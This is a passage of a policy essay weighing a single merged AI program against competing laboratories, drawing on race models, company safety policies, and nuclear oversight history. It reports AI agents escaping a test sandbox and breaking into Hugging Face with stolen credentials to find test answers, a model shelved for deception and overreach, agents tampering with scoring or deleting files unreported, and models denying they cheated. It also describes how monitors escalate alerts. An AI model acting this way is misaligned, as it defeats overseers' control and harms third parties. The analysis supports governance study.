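The models treat each developer as one decision-maker, but people also compete within organisations, as the Soviet chief designers did. Directors of a merged AI program could compete for computing power, or rush to keep their promises, as NASA did with the Space Shuttle. In Gan's terms, *N* would be greater than one within such a program, and its hurdle would be higher than 0.25 percent.

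Foreign rivals are a larger omission. Gan's single developer is patient because nobody else can win the prize, but an American program could still lose it to Chinese developers if they continued. As a rough illustration, putting a single American program and an equal Chinese one into his formula (*N* = 2) gives a hurdle of 5 percent a month and a 53 percent chance of catastrophe. That chance is much closer to the result for three racing laboratories than to the 6 percent for one.

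Abraham and colleagues model the international race as two countries that each choose between a normal pace and a faster one that gives less attention to risk. If the advantage of being first outweighs the perceived danger, both are likely to accelerate. If the danger outweighs the advantage, both would prefer to slow down together, and an agreement to do so becomes more stable, but they may still accelerate because neither dares to slow down alone. Merging the laboratories in each country might make an agreement easier because fewer parties would have to sign it.

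Pooling computing power could also make a merged program faster. Gan's model holds each laboratory's computing power fixed, so going from three laboratories to one removes two-thirds of the chips, which a real merger would keep. By his formula for research speed, a program with three times the computing power that still spent half of it on capability would finish the takeoff in about 12.5 months instead of 18. A patient program could cancel this effect by spending a smaller share on capability research.

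Finally, none of these models includes the possibility that several laboratories would catch one another's mistakes. Gan assumes that the single developer is as skilled and well informed as each of the three it replaces, even though nobody outside it could test its methods on an equally advanced system. In his figures, three racing laboratories have a cumulative hazard of 1.39 and the single developer, at its slow pace, about 0.06. The single developer could therefore be roughly 23 times as dangerous at every stage before it became the worse choice. In the lower-hazard case the factor is about seven. But if politicians would tolerate only a 12-month delay, it falls to a little over two, and an undetected flaw in the program's main safety method could easily increase the danger by that much. Three laboratories under the same 12-month rule would be just as slow, and if one had the flaw, the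 other two might find it.

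## What competition has done to safety work at AI companies

The race models predict that laboratories with close rivals will neglect safety. The conduct of AI companies in 2025 and 2026 is only a rough test of this, because nobody has run a consolidated frontier program to compare them with. All of these companies had rivals, so a lapse at any of them might have come from racing or from faults that a monopolist would share. The most useful cases are those in which a company named its rivals as the reason for a decision, or gave something up to be careful.

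### Less time for testing

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving some testers only days to look for dangers in its new models. Testers of GPT-4, released in 2023, had several months, and one of them said that some dangerous abilities were found only after two months. The newspaper attributed the change to pressure to release quickly and stay ahead of competitors.

OpenAI gave another explanation for the shorter testing. It said it was updating its models more often, in many cases without a major new training run, and building automated tests that could keep up. Automation is a good reason for faster testing, but automated tests find only what someone has thought to look for, so they are likely to miss a danger that takes an expert two months to find. Short testing also doesn't prove that rivals are to blame, since NASA hurried its preparations for Challenger without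 a domestic competitor.

Releases have not slowed since. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, followed it with Sol and Luna, and was preparing GPT-6.1 Astra for October. On that schedule, a company cannot spend several months testing each model.

### Promises that depend on rivals

Since 2023 the leading developers have published policies that list dangerous abilities a model might acquire and the safeguards each would require. Some of these policies let the company relax its requirements if a competitor is less careful. OpenAI added such a clause to its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, writing that "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to confirm first that the danger had changed, to announce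 the adjustment publicly, and to keep its own safeguards at "a level more protective". *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reported that the same revision stopped treating mass manipulation as a critical risk.

Anthropic and Google said before OpenAI did that their safeguards might depend on what other developers did. Anthropic's policy of October 2024 allowed it to lower its safeguards if another developer passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards, provided it acknowledged the risk and pressed the US government to regulate. In February 2025 Google wrote that whether it adopted its own protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. A year later Anthropic dropped its pledge to stop training if it could not guarantee adequate safeguards. It argued that the world could become less safe if careful developers paused while others carried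 on.

These clauses are based on the idea that once a rival has released something dangerous, one more company's caution does the public little good. That is true in Polborn's model, but not if each laboratory can have its own accident. The serious incidents of 2026 began in individual companies' tests, so one more company's caution would still have done some good.

The clauses are good evidence that rivalry weakens commitments, because the companies name their rivals as the reason. They are weaker evidence that rivalry changes behaviour, because a company may never use an exemption it has written. In May, OpenAI (2026) still described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of how it manages the most serious risks, and the changes it announced that summer made its requirements stricter.

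### What companies spend on safety

Figures on safety investment are scarce. In 2023 OpenAI formed a team to work on controlling superintelligence and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then, to be used over four years. It dissolved the team less than a year later. Jan Leike, one of the team's two leaders, said when he left that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products", and Fortune reported that the team never received its share of computing power.

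OpenAI's more recent *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) puts the computing power used for monitoring at roughly 20 percent of that used to run the monitored models. Detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every token, or fragment of text, it produces. They pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and any available reasoning. In the most serious cases, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false.

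That 20 percent applies only to the work that OpenAI monitors. If that work used half of the company's computing power, monitoring would use a tenth of the total. The figure also leaves out research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems behave as their makers intend. Without comparable numbers from other developers, nobody can tell whether companies under more competitive pressure spend less, or whether the 5 percent that Gan assumed for safety research is realistic.

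Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, thinks the laboratories are "massively underinvesting" in alignment and safety. He adds in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that spending more would be in each laboratory's own interest, partly because customers would adopt its products more readily. If he is right, much of the shortfall is a business mistake rather than a result of racing, and the managers of a single program could make it too.

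### A break-in and a pause

In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that its newly launched GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger research model had broken out of a closed test environment. The models reached the internet and used stolen credentials to enter the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for the answers to the cybersecurity test they were taking. Hugging Face contained the intrusion days before OpenAI linked it to its own testing (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

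OpenAI concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and did not cover every run in which a model could use tools. It is unclear whether competition caused that gap. A company in less of a hurry might have monitored all of those runs, but a company without rivals could also have misjudged which ones were dangerous.

After a public embarrassment, OpenAI immediately stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access, then resumed that work piece by piece. For two weeks it paused reinforcement learning, which trains models by trial and reward, on the models it planned to release next. It also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays" but gave no sum. None of its rivals had agreed to stop at the same time, so competition does not prevent a laboratory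 from slowing down alone for a few weeks, at least after such an embarrassment.

The interruption can't have held up OpenAI's main product for long. On 7 August the company concluded that its next model, Astra, might have critical cyber capabilities, the highest danger level in its framework. It added safeguards and launched GPT-6 Astra the following month. The hold on the largest training run may have been a bigger setback, but outsiders don't know how long it lasted or what OpenAI would have gained from the run.

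### The model OpenAI did not release

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the model was also willing to go beyond what it had been asked to do without checking back.

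OpenAI did not publish the cost. It lost at least some of the money it spent developing the model, and the sales it might have made from a system that was better at working without human help. But it had three new GPT-6 models on the market that month and released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so customers waited a few weeks longer than planned for an upgrade.

OpenAI also had a commercial reason to be cautious in this case. People who give an AI agent access to their email and files don't want it to deceive them or do things they never asked for. A harder test of restraint would be a model that customers loved but that endangered other people. Still, the case shows that OpenAI could cancel a major release at short notice, which is surprising given some of the more pessimistic accounts of the race.

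An earlier delay may have hurt Anthropic more. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, told the Council on Foreign Relations that the company held back the first version of its model Claude for roughly six months, just before ChatGPT appeared, because it was unsure how safe the model was and did not want to start a race. Amodei thinks the delay had "real commercial consequences", and the race began anyway when OpenAI released ChatGPT. This fits Gan's finding that one careful laboratory achieves much less than a rule that binds everyone.

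### Rivals as examiners

In the summer of 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models, with some of the usual safeguards relaxed, and published the results. Anthropic's testers found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than Claude to cooperate with harmful requests, although OpenAI's reasoning model o3 did well. OpenAI's testers found that Claude refused to answer up to 70 percent of the questions in some tests of factual accuracy. OpenAI's own reasoning models refused far less often but made up more answers.

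Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that exchanges between laboratories help catch each one's blind spots. Los Alamos and Livermore have long checked each other's work on nuclear warheads in this way. Competition between AI companies creates a second team that can do this checking, without anyone having to plan it.

Competition also hinders cooperation on safety. During the same summer, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's ordinary access to Claude for breaking its terms of service, but said it would still allow access for safety tests. Felstead adds that fear of antitrust law may deter companies from working together on safety, even if the fear is unfounded.

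A year later Elon Musk, the founder of xAI, was still proposing mutual testing, in which competitors would have a week or two to review each new model. He said competitors understand the technology better than officials do and have "an incentive to keep the others honest" (quoted in Huamani, 2026, *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*). Competitors also have an incentive to exaggerate problems, since a false alarm could delay a rival's product.

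### The race to the top

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) explains his theory of how competition can make the whole industry safer, which he calls the "race to the top". When recruits join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few have done so, he writes, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice. Customers and the press sometimes have a similar effect, and rivals can adopt any safety method that Anthropic publishes.

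Amodei is describing his own company's influence, but a critic partly supports him. *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (CA23, 2026) calls the company's approach deeply flawed but accepts that it has probably improved some competitors' safety practices. A recent example is embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with much the same access as its employees. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic committed to having them, and OpenAI made the same commitment within four days. However, the Hugging Face break-in had alarmed both companies, so OpenAI might have done this without Anthropic's example.

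Weaker practices can spread in the same way. The exemptions for careless rivals appeared at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI within about six months of one another. Amodei admits a tension in his theory, because Anthropic has the most influence when it leads, but staying in the lead speeds up the whole field. He says the company has often given up revenue or "substantial chunks" of its lead for its mission. CA23 doubts that Anthropic will have much of a lead left to give up, and expects it to be less than a month ahead when it most needs time for safety research.

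### Reading the cheating rates

Competition can also reward safety through public comparisons. On 1 December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a test of how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The startup keeps the test items private so that developers can't train on them. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), it put 20 models through 25 scenarios and repeated each variant five times. Cheating included tampering with the scoring and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. One agent, asked to free up space in a shared store, deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report it.

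| Model | Developer | Runs in which it cheated (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0 |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8 |

The spread is far too wide to be chance, and it shows that today's training methods don't inevitably produce frequent cheating. Without other developers to compare, a government might have taken a rate of 50 percent as normal for the technology. This comparison is a benefit of having several programs, and it is especially useful because most public safety data comes from the developers' own tests, as InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report, points out.

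Small differences in the table mean much less. A model that always cheated in one of the 25 scenarios and never in the others would score 4 percent, so a single scenario could account for the whole gap between GPT-6.2 Astra and the two Claude models. The table is also a poor guide to which companies are careful, because one Google model has a fairly low score and another has the highest.

The results also don't show that competition made the best models honest. The makers of the worst models have competitors too, so competition alone can't explain why some models cheat so rarely. OpenAI had a strong reason besides competition to work on the problem after its agents broke into Hugging Face. And the tracker was only days old in early December, too new to have influenced any of the models on it.

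A low score on ordinary tasks may not carry over to other work. In July the UK's AI Security Institute tested five frontier models on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). Models may also behave better when they recognise a test.

Customers have good reason to use such a ranking, because they don't want to buy an agent that deletes a colleague's files. They have less reason to pay for protection against harm to strangers. For example, a test that OpenAI was running for its own purposes harmed Hugging Face, and no buyer could demand better safeguards.

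### What people inside the companies say

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". It said each company and country was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down, in case AI research became so automated that progress outran human control. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. The number of signatures later passed 1,300, according to IFP, a Washington think tank.

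By one count on the first evening, using staff numbers from LinkedIn, 9.8 percent of Anthropic's employees had signed the statement, along with 3.3 percent of OpenAI's and 1.9 percent of Google DeepMind's. Meta's chief scientist also signed, but Mowshowitz noticed that xAI was missing. Some signatories, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, knew the competitive pressure first-hand, so their testimony deserves weight. Employees of OpenAI and Anthropic were not defying their companies by signing, though. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that both companies endorsed the statement and that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company had helped shape the wording. Blaming competition can also help a company avoid explaining its own choices.

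Amodei went further on 12 September. At the start of the year he had called the idea of substantially slowing the technology "fundamentally untenable", but in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) he wrote that the companies must slow the improvement of their models. His reasons were the Hugging Face break-in and the growing use of AI to build its successors. He feared that within six to 12 months a similar group of agents could take over much of the internet. He argued that slowing down in 2023 would have made little sense because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment, but that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the danger.

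His plan begins with embedded evaluators, which a company can accept on its own. It then requires developers in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and finally calls for an understanding with authoritarian governments. The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown* reports that a few days before the essay appeared, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, left the industry and accused the two companies of "gambling with our lives".

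The other leaders were divided. Altman supported a slower pace and said that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness". In Lehane's *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026), OpenAI had already promised to slow or stop work on systems it could not make safe enough, and had called for mandatory national rules. Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind agreed with Amodei, though Hassabis thought the details needed work. Satya Nadella of Microsoft welcomed "deliberate pacing" but did not want a handful of companies to control it.

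Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia rejected a coordinated slowdown. Zuckerberg argued that every laboratory already has the responsibility and the incentive to train its models safely, and faces "significant liability" if those models cause harm. Huang said market forces were enough and no new laws were needed. Their argument works for ordinary product failures, such as the faults that kept GPT-6.1 Astra off the market, but it is weak for a catastrophe because no company could pay for the damage.

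Both sides have commercial interests in the answer. Nvidia sells chips to companies that are racing. A slowdown that bound everyone would help the leading companies keep their position, and Amodei presents it as a way to gain time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". These companies' support for a common rule is therefore weaker evidence of caution than giving something up on their own would be.

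In November Anthropic unilaterally pledged that, for 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, it would not use that model for research on making future AI more capable. Amodei called this a first small step and an experiment. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström thought it absurdly small. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he supposes that AI might need six more generations of Claude to reach a decisive level once it is improving itself. Six waits of 14 days total 84 days, far short of the year or two that Amodei wanted.

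Competition probably explains much of that difference. Anthropic argued in June that a pause by one laboratory would mainly change who was in the lead (Quartz, 2026). The laboratory would also lose customers and staff during the pause. A merged American program would not risk losing its lead to OpenAI or Google. But Amodei also refuses to let authoritarian states build powerful AI first, and the managers of a merged program could use the same reason to wait 14 days instead of a year.

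## Overseeing one program and overseeing many

The managers of a merged program could find reasons to hurry, just as rival companies do, so someone outside the program would have to check their work. An overseer needs information about what developers are building, the expertise to understand it, independence from people who want the work to go ahead, and the power to stop it.

### What an overseer needs

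An overseer has more sources of information when there are several companies, because they test each other's models and employees who leave can describe what they saw. But the overseer also has to divide its staff among them. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the European Union's unit for evaluating AI models had 36 staff when it was about to gain new powers. Divided equally among ten developers, that is fewer than four people each, and they may not have time to visit the least careful developer. With a single program, all 36 could work beside its researchers. However, they would depend more on what its managers chose to show them, because secrecy rules could prevent former employees from speaking and no domestic rival would be testing the models.

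A merger would also leave few experts outside the program, which would employ most of the people who understand frontier models. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* suggests recruiting overseers from independent research groups such as METR and Redwood Research. It warns that experience in machine learning is not enough, citing a survey of 111 AI experts in which most had never heard of basic ideas about catastrophic risk.

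The usual threat to independence is regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the industry it regulates. This can happen without bribery, because officials may rely on companies for information, hope to work for them later, or answer to politicians whom the companies support. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to a political committee aligned with President Trump, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). That doesn't prove the money changed any policy. But competing companies sometimes want different things, as Anthropic and Meta did over a slowdown. If the government ran the only program, the inspectors might answer to the same president who had ordered the program to succeed.

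Officials can stop work more easily when there are alternatives, as NASA found when it had Crew Dragon to fall back on. They would hesitate longer to suspend the only program. But if a danger were common to every laboratory, they could halt a consolidated program with one order instead of issuing one to each of five competing programs.

### Comparing one company with another

Having several companies also lets an overseer judge each by the others. The economist Andrei Shleifer worked out how in a 1985 article on what he called yardstick competition. He was thinking of local monopolies, such as water companies, whose regulator doesn't know how cheaply a well-run company could operate. If the regulator sets each company's price at its own cost, the company gains nothing by saving money. Shleifer's rule instead sets the price at the average cost of the other companies:

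*p*ᵢ = (sum of the other companies' costs) / (*N* − 1)

Suppose a regulator lets each of three similar companies charge the average cost of the other two. Each spends $100 a year per household, so each may charge $100. If one cuts its cost to $90, it can still charge $100, because the other two haven't changed, and it keeps the $10. The others may now charge only $95, the average of $100 and $90, so they lose $5 per household until they cut their own costs. Once all three spend $90, the price falls to $90 and customers get the whole saving, even though the regulator never had to know that $90 was possible.

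A safety regulator could fine AI companies in the same way, charging each one for every percentage point by which its failure rate exceeds its rivals' average. If the fines were based on Gray Swan's cheating rates, which were 0.8 percent for OpenAI, 4.1 for Anthropic, 8.0 for Google's better model and 50.9 for xAI, then xAI's yardstick would be 4.3 percent and it would pay a large fine. But xAI's rate would raise Google's yardstick to 18.6 percent, so Google would pay nothing despite a rate ten times OpenAI's. Using the median of the rivals' rates instead would lower Google's yardstick to 4.1 percent, and Google would be fined.

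Companies under such a scheme could agree not to try very hard, or train their models to do well on whatever the regulator measures. In Shleifer's model, the regulator must also be willing to let a bad performer go bankrupt, but NASA's protection of Starliner suggests that a government may not be.

Two further problems matter more for AI. Comparing laboratories doesn't reveal a flaw they all share, and it reveals little about their risk of very rare disasters. If each of five laboratories had an independent 1 percent chance of causing a disaster each year, there would be none in 95 percent of years, and the regulator could learn almost nothing about which laboratory was the most dangerous. Comparisons work best for small, frequent failures, which are useful warnings of large ones only if both have the same causes.

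The overseer of a single program could compare the program's latest model only with its earlier ones, or with foreign models that the overseer knew less about. The overseer could ask for two internal teams, as the nuclear weapons program did with Los Alamos and Livermore, but otherwise it would need to know for itself what good work looks like.

### The Atomic Energy Commission

The United States once put one body in charge of both building a dangerous technology and keeping it safe. Congress created the Atomic Energy Commission in 1946 to take over the Manhattan Project's work. A 1954 law opened nuclear power to private companies, and the Commission then had to encourage the industry as well as protect the public from it.

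The two duties soon conflicted. In 1956 a group of companies wanted to build Fermi 1, an experimental reactor near Detroit. The Commission's advisory committee of reactor experts found too little evidence that it could run safely at that site. The Commission withheld the committee's report from the public and issued a construction permit anyway, arguing that the builders could prove the reactor safe before it started. In October 1966 a loose piece of metal blocked the flow of coolant and part of the core melted, though nobody was hurt.

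The Commission also withheld findings about how bad an accident could be. A study it published in 1957 estimated that the worst case might kill 3,400 people. In the mid-1960s, its experts revisited the question for larger reactors and reached much higher estimates, but the Commission did not release that work until 1973.

By then the Commission was in trouble over emergency cooling, the system that floods a reactor with water if a pipe breaks. In small-scale tests in Idaho around the end of 1970, most of the emergency water escaped without reaching the model core. The Commission wrote interim standards and kept licensing plants. At public hearings that began in January 1972, outside critics cross-examined the Commission's own specialists, and several turned out to doubt the standards. Their doubts became public only because outsiders had the right to question them.

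In October 1974 Congress abolished the Commission. It gave safety and licensing to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), and reactor development and nuclear weapons to another agency, which later became part of the Department of Energy. The separation helped, but after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, a presidential commission found that some of the earlier promotional attitude still influenced the NRC.

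The weapons factories are a closer parallel to a secret government AI program, because even after the split, the agency that ran them was also largely responsible for judging their safety. In June 1989, FBI agents raided the Energy Department's Rocky Flats plant near Denver, which made plutonium parts for bombs. The contractor that ran the plant later pleaded guilty to environmental crimes and paid $18.5 million. Congress had by then created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, an outside body to examine such sites, more than 40 years after the government began making nuclear weapons.

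### The Navy's reactors

The Navy's reactor program also judged its own work, with much better results. Hyman Rickover, an engineer and later an admiral, ran it from 1949 until 1982. He held posts in both the Navy and the Atomic Energy Commission, so he could appeal to one when the other obstructed him. His office, now called Naval Reactors, was responsible for each reactor from design to disposal, and for training the people who ran it. He interviewed the officers himself. His representatives at shipyards and laboratories reported directly to him, which kept contractors from hiding problems.

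Rickover would also stop work. In September 1954, a small steam pipe burst on the *Nautilus*, the first nuclear submarine, while it was at the dock. Somebody had installed ordinary pipe in place of a stronger type. The shipyard's records didn't show where else this had happened, so Rickover had all the suspect piping torn out and replaced, although the Navy was waiting for the ship.

The American naval reactor program reports that its reactors have run for more than 7,000 reactor-years without a reactor accident or a release of radioactivity that harmed people or the environment. The Navy has lost two nuclear submarines, *Thresher* in 1963 and *Scorpion* in 1968, with 228 people on board, and attributes neither loss to a reactor accident. But it believes that after a leak elsewhere in the submarine, *Thresher*'s reactor shut down automatically, which its designers considered safe, and left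 the submarine without the power to surface. Rickover afterwards shortened the restart procedure.

Rickover's incentives were probably more important to this record than state control. The Soviet navy's reactors were also state-controlled, yet they had several serious accidents, including an explosion during refuelling near Vladivostok in 1985 that killed ten people. The Atomic Energy Commission wanted a growing industry and could count each new plant as progress, whereas Rickover would have been blamed personally for a reactor that failed. He also went on the first sea trials of most of the submarines. His long tenure meant he would still be in charge when his mistakes came to light. After he left, the government fixed his successors' terms at eight years, far longer than most military postings.

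Rickover's approach may still not suit AI. His engineers understood the physics of their reactors and could test a full-sized one on land before sending another to sea. After trying liquid sodium as a coolant in one submarine, he settled on water-cooled reactors, and the program refined the same basic design for decades. AI researchers can't yet explain much of what happens inside their models, and each new model may behave differently from the last. Model weights can also be copied and used elsewhere, unlike a reactor installed in a ship.

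The civilian nuclear program tried Rickover's methods, with poor results. From 1964 Milton Shaw, who had worked for Rickover, ran the Atomic Energy Commission's reactor development and imposed similarly strict standards. He gave priority to a new type of reactor that would produce more fuel than it used, while research on the safety of ordinary reactors fell behind. In 1973 the Commission took safety research away from him. Rickover's kind of discipline had made people better at reaching the organisation's main goal, which in this case was a new reactor rather than safety.

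### The White House accord

Present American oversight of AI relies mostly on the companies. President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of control and audit:

- The company monitors its models' abilities and alignment during training and use, and makes sure they don't break into other systems.
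- An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that staff fix any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
- An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of them and oversees the repairs.

The accord carries no penalties and sets no limit on the speed of AI development. Trump called it "morally binding", and the text leaves room for its steps to become law later (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). He also said the companies would be "policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). The companies agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, but none of the four layers lets one company inspect another, and the auditors do not report to the government.

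Curi (2026) reported in *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* that Scott Kupor, a vice chair of the government's task force, and others believe outside audits and reports to a company's board have serious consequences under securities law. A board that ignored an auditor's warning and misled shareholders could end up in court. But securities law protects investors, and a company can comply by telling them truthfully about a danger to everyone else. Basu noted a warning in Anthropic's leaked prospectus that the company's technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

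The task force, called the Super Intelligence Force, adopted its charter on 15 October. The charter gave it 120 days, until about 12 February 2027, to settle how the government should handle AI. According to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, it commissioned a report on the risks from the president's science advisers and planned a system for companies to report breaches and other incidents. It discussed no new rules. Its first action came after an Anthropic model submitted visa applications during testing, when it told companies to report and immediately correct such behaviour. Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, called this a rare attempt by the administration to exert more power over the companies.

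On 3 December the task force and the six companies agreed on the accord's first deadlines. By the end of 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. The companies "will aim" to have their board committees meet by the same date, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan pointed out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. In early December the companies had only promised to hire auditors, so it was too soon to judge the audits.

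The Commerce Department has itself reviewed leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, but companies take part voluntarily. The task force's instructions resemble the Atomic Energy Commission's. Kupor told Curi that it must find a safe path without holding up innovation, and that "we need to win". Another of its purposes is in the headline of AFP's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026). A body responsible for both the safety and the speed of AI development will probably favour speed when the two conflict, unless Congress separates the jobs.

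### Rules that companies must follow

Binding rules exist in Europe and in some American states. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their access to the European market and fine their makers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) explains that the makers of the most advanced models must take measures against dangers including loss of human control.

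The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after gaining the power to do so (Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). It can demand documents and order corrections, and has opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers. But legal powers don't help an agency that hears about problems late. Brando Benifei, who led work on the law in the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face from a company blog post, according to a Chinese business news report (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*).

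California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier AI that cover transparency, safety plans and incident reports (AEI, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026). Illinois also requires annual audits by independent third parties (Edinger, *Illinois’ Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight*, 2026). Its governor signed the law on 6 July (WGLT, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, 2026), about seven months after Trump warned states not to regulate AI (Levy, *Trump tried to block state AI regulations*, 2026).

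OpenAI wants Congress to replace the state laws with a national one. Its *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026) would make a stronger Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing body, the main federal overseer. According to Khan's line-by-line review, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), CAISI would have to evaluate each frontier model before release but could not block one. A company could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline, so the requirement would be weaker if CAISI were short of staff.

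CAISI would also develop its tests with the companies it was testing. Khan warns that a body that keeps revising its own standards is always open to influence from whoever knows the most about the technology. Congress might also cancel the state laws before the federal tests existed, leaving neither in force for a time. Unlike OpenAI's plan, Anthropic's proposal would include the power to stop work. It is modelled on aviation regulation, and the government could block or reverse a release that failed its tests.

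Khan thinks that, with only about five frontier laboratories, government assessors might be faster and more independent than a new industry of private auditors. This weakens one argument for a merger, because a well-funded agency could inspect five sites closely and still compare them.

### Seven safety features for one program

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* proposes seven ways to make an AGI project run by the US government safer, drawing on interviews with experts in AI safety and governance. It takes no position on whether the government should take over AGI development.

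| Feature | Main provisions |
|---|---|
| Information escalation | Regular and emergency reports of dangerous abilities; protection for staff who dissent |
| Pause protocols | Danger thresholds, emergency halts and safety checkpoints |
| Board oversight | Technical experts with legal power to refuse a training run or use |
| Audit and risk monitoring | One team to examine the safety work and another to estimate the danger |
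| Geopolitics division | Intelligence on foreign programs and plans for crises |
| Verification project | Tools for checking that countries keep agreements to limit AI |
| Automated research plan | Limits on the use of AI to speed up AI research |

Better reporting would have been of limited help to the Atomic Energy Commission, because its leaders already knew that their advisers doubted Fermi 1 and had the unpublished accident estimates. Rickover's reporting system worked because he acted on bad news. Under the proposed dissent channel, a panel would have to settle each complaint rather than just pass it upwards, and the employee could remain anonymous by sending a representative. Such a channel might have helped the Commission's cooling specialists. It would have been more useful if the panel had reported to someone outside the Commission, such as a congressional committee with access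 to secrets.

The proposal for pauses has good support in both histories. Any member of the technical staff could halt a training run immediately, but a longer halt would need approval from more senior people. Before each major step, the staff would have to present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the step is safe, and a supermajority of the board would have to approve it. Rickover followed the same principle when he replaced the *Nautilus*'s pipes without waiting for proof that they were bad. At Fermi 1, the Commission let construction begin without evidence that the reactor was safe, and the companies had already built it when the Commission had to decide whether it could run. An AI program that had spent billions on a training run would face similar pressure to proceed, so the checkpoint before training matters most.

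According to the study, nobody can yet write a full safety case for models much more advanced than today's. Applying its rule strictly would therefore stop the program, perhaps for years, whereas Rickover never had to ask the Navy for a pause of unknown length.

A board of experts offers little protection if its duties conflict with safety. The Atomic Energy Commission was a board of five civilians whom the president appointed and the Senate confirmed, and it had full power to refuse a licence, but its main mistake was to promote nuclear power while regulating it. The study avoids this by limiting the AI board to technical safety, though such a board would not stop a government from misusing a system that worked safely. The study would also make the board's decisions binding. The experts who opposed Fermi 1 could only advise, and the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board still can't force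 the Energy Department to accept its recommendations. Naval Reactors has no such board, but its director's eight-year term suggests that the AI board's members should stay in office longer than the president who chose them.

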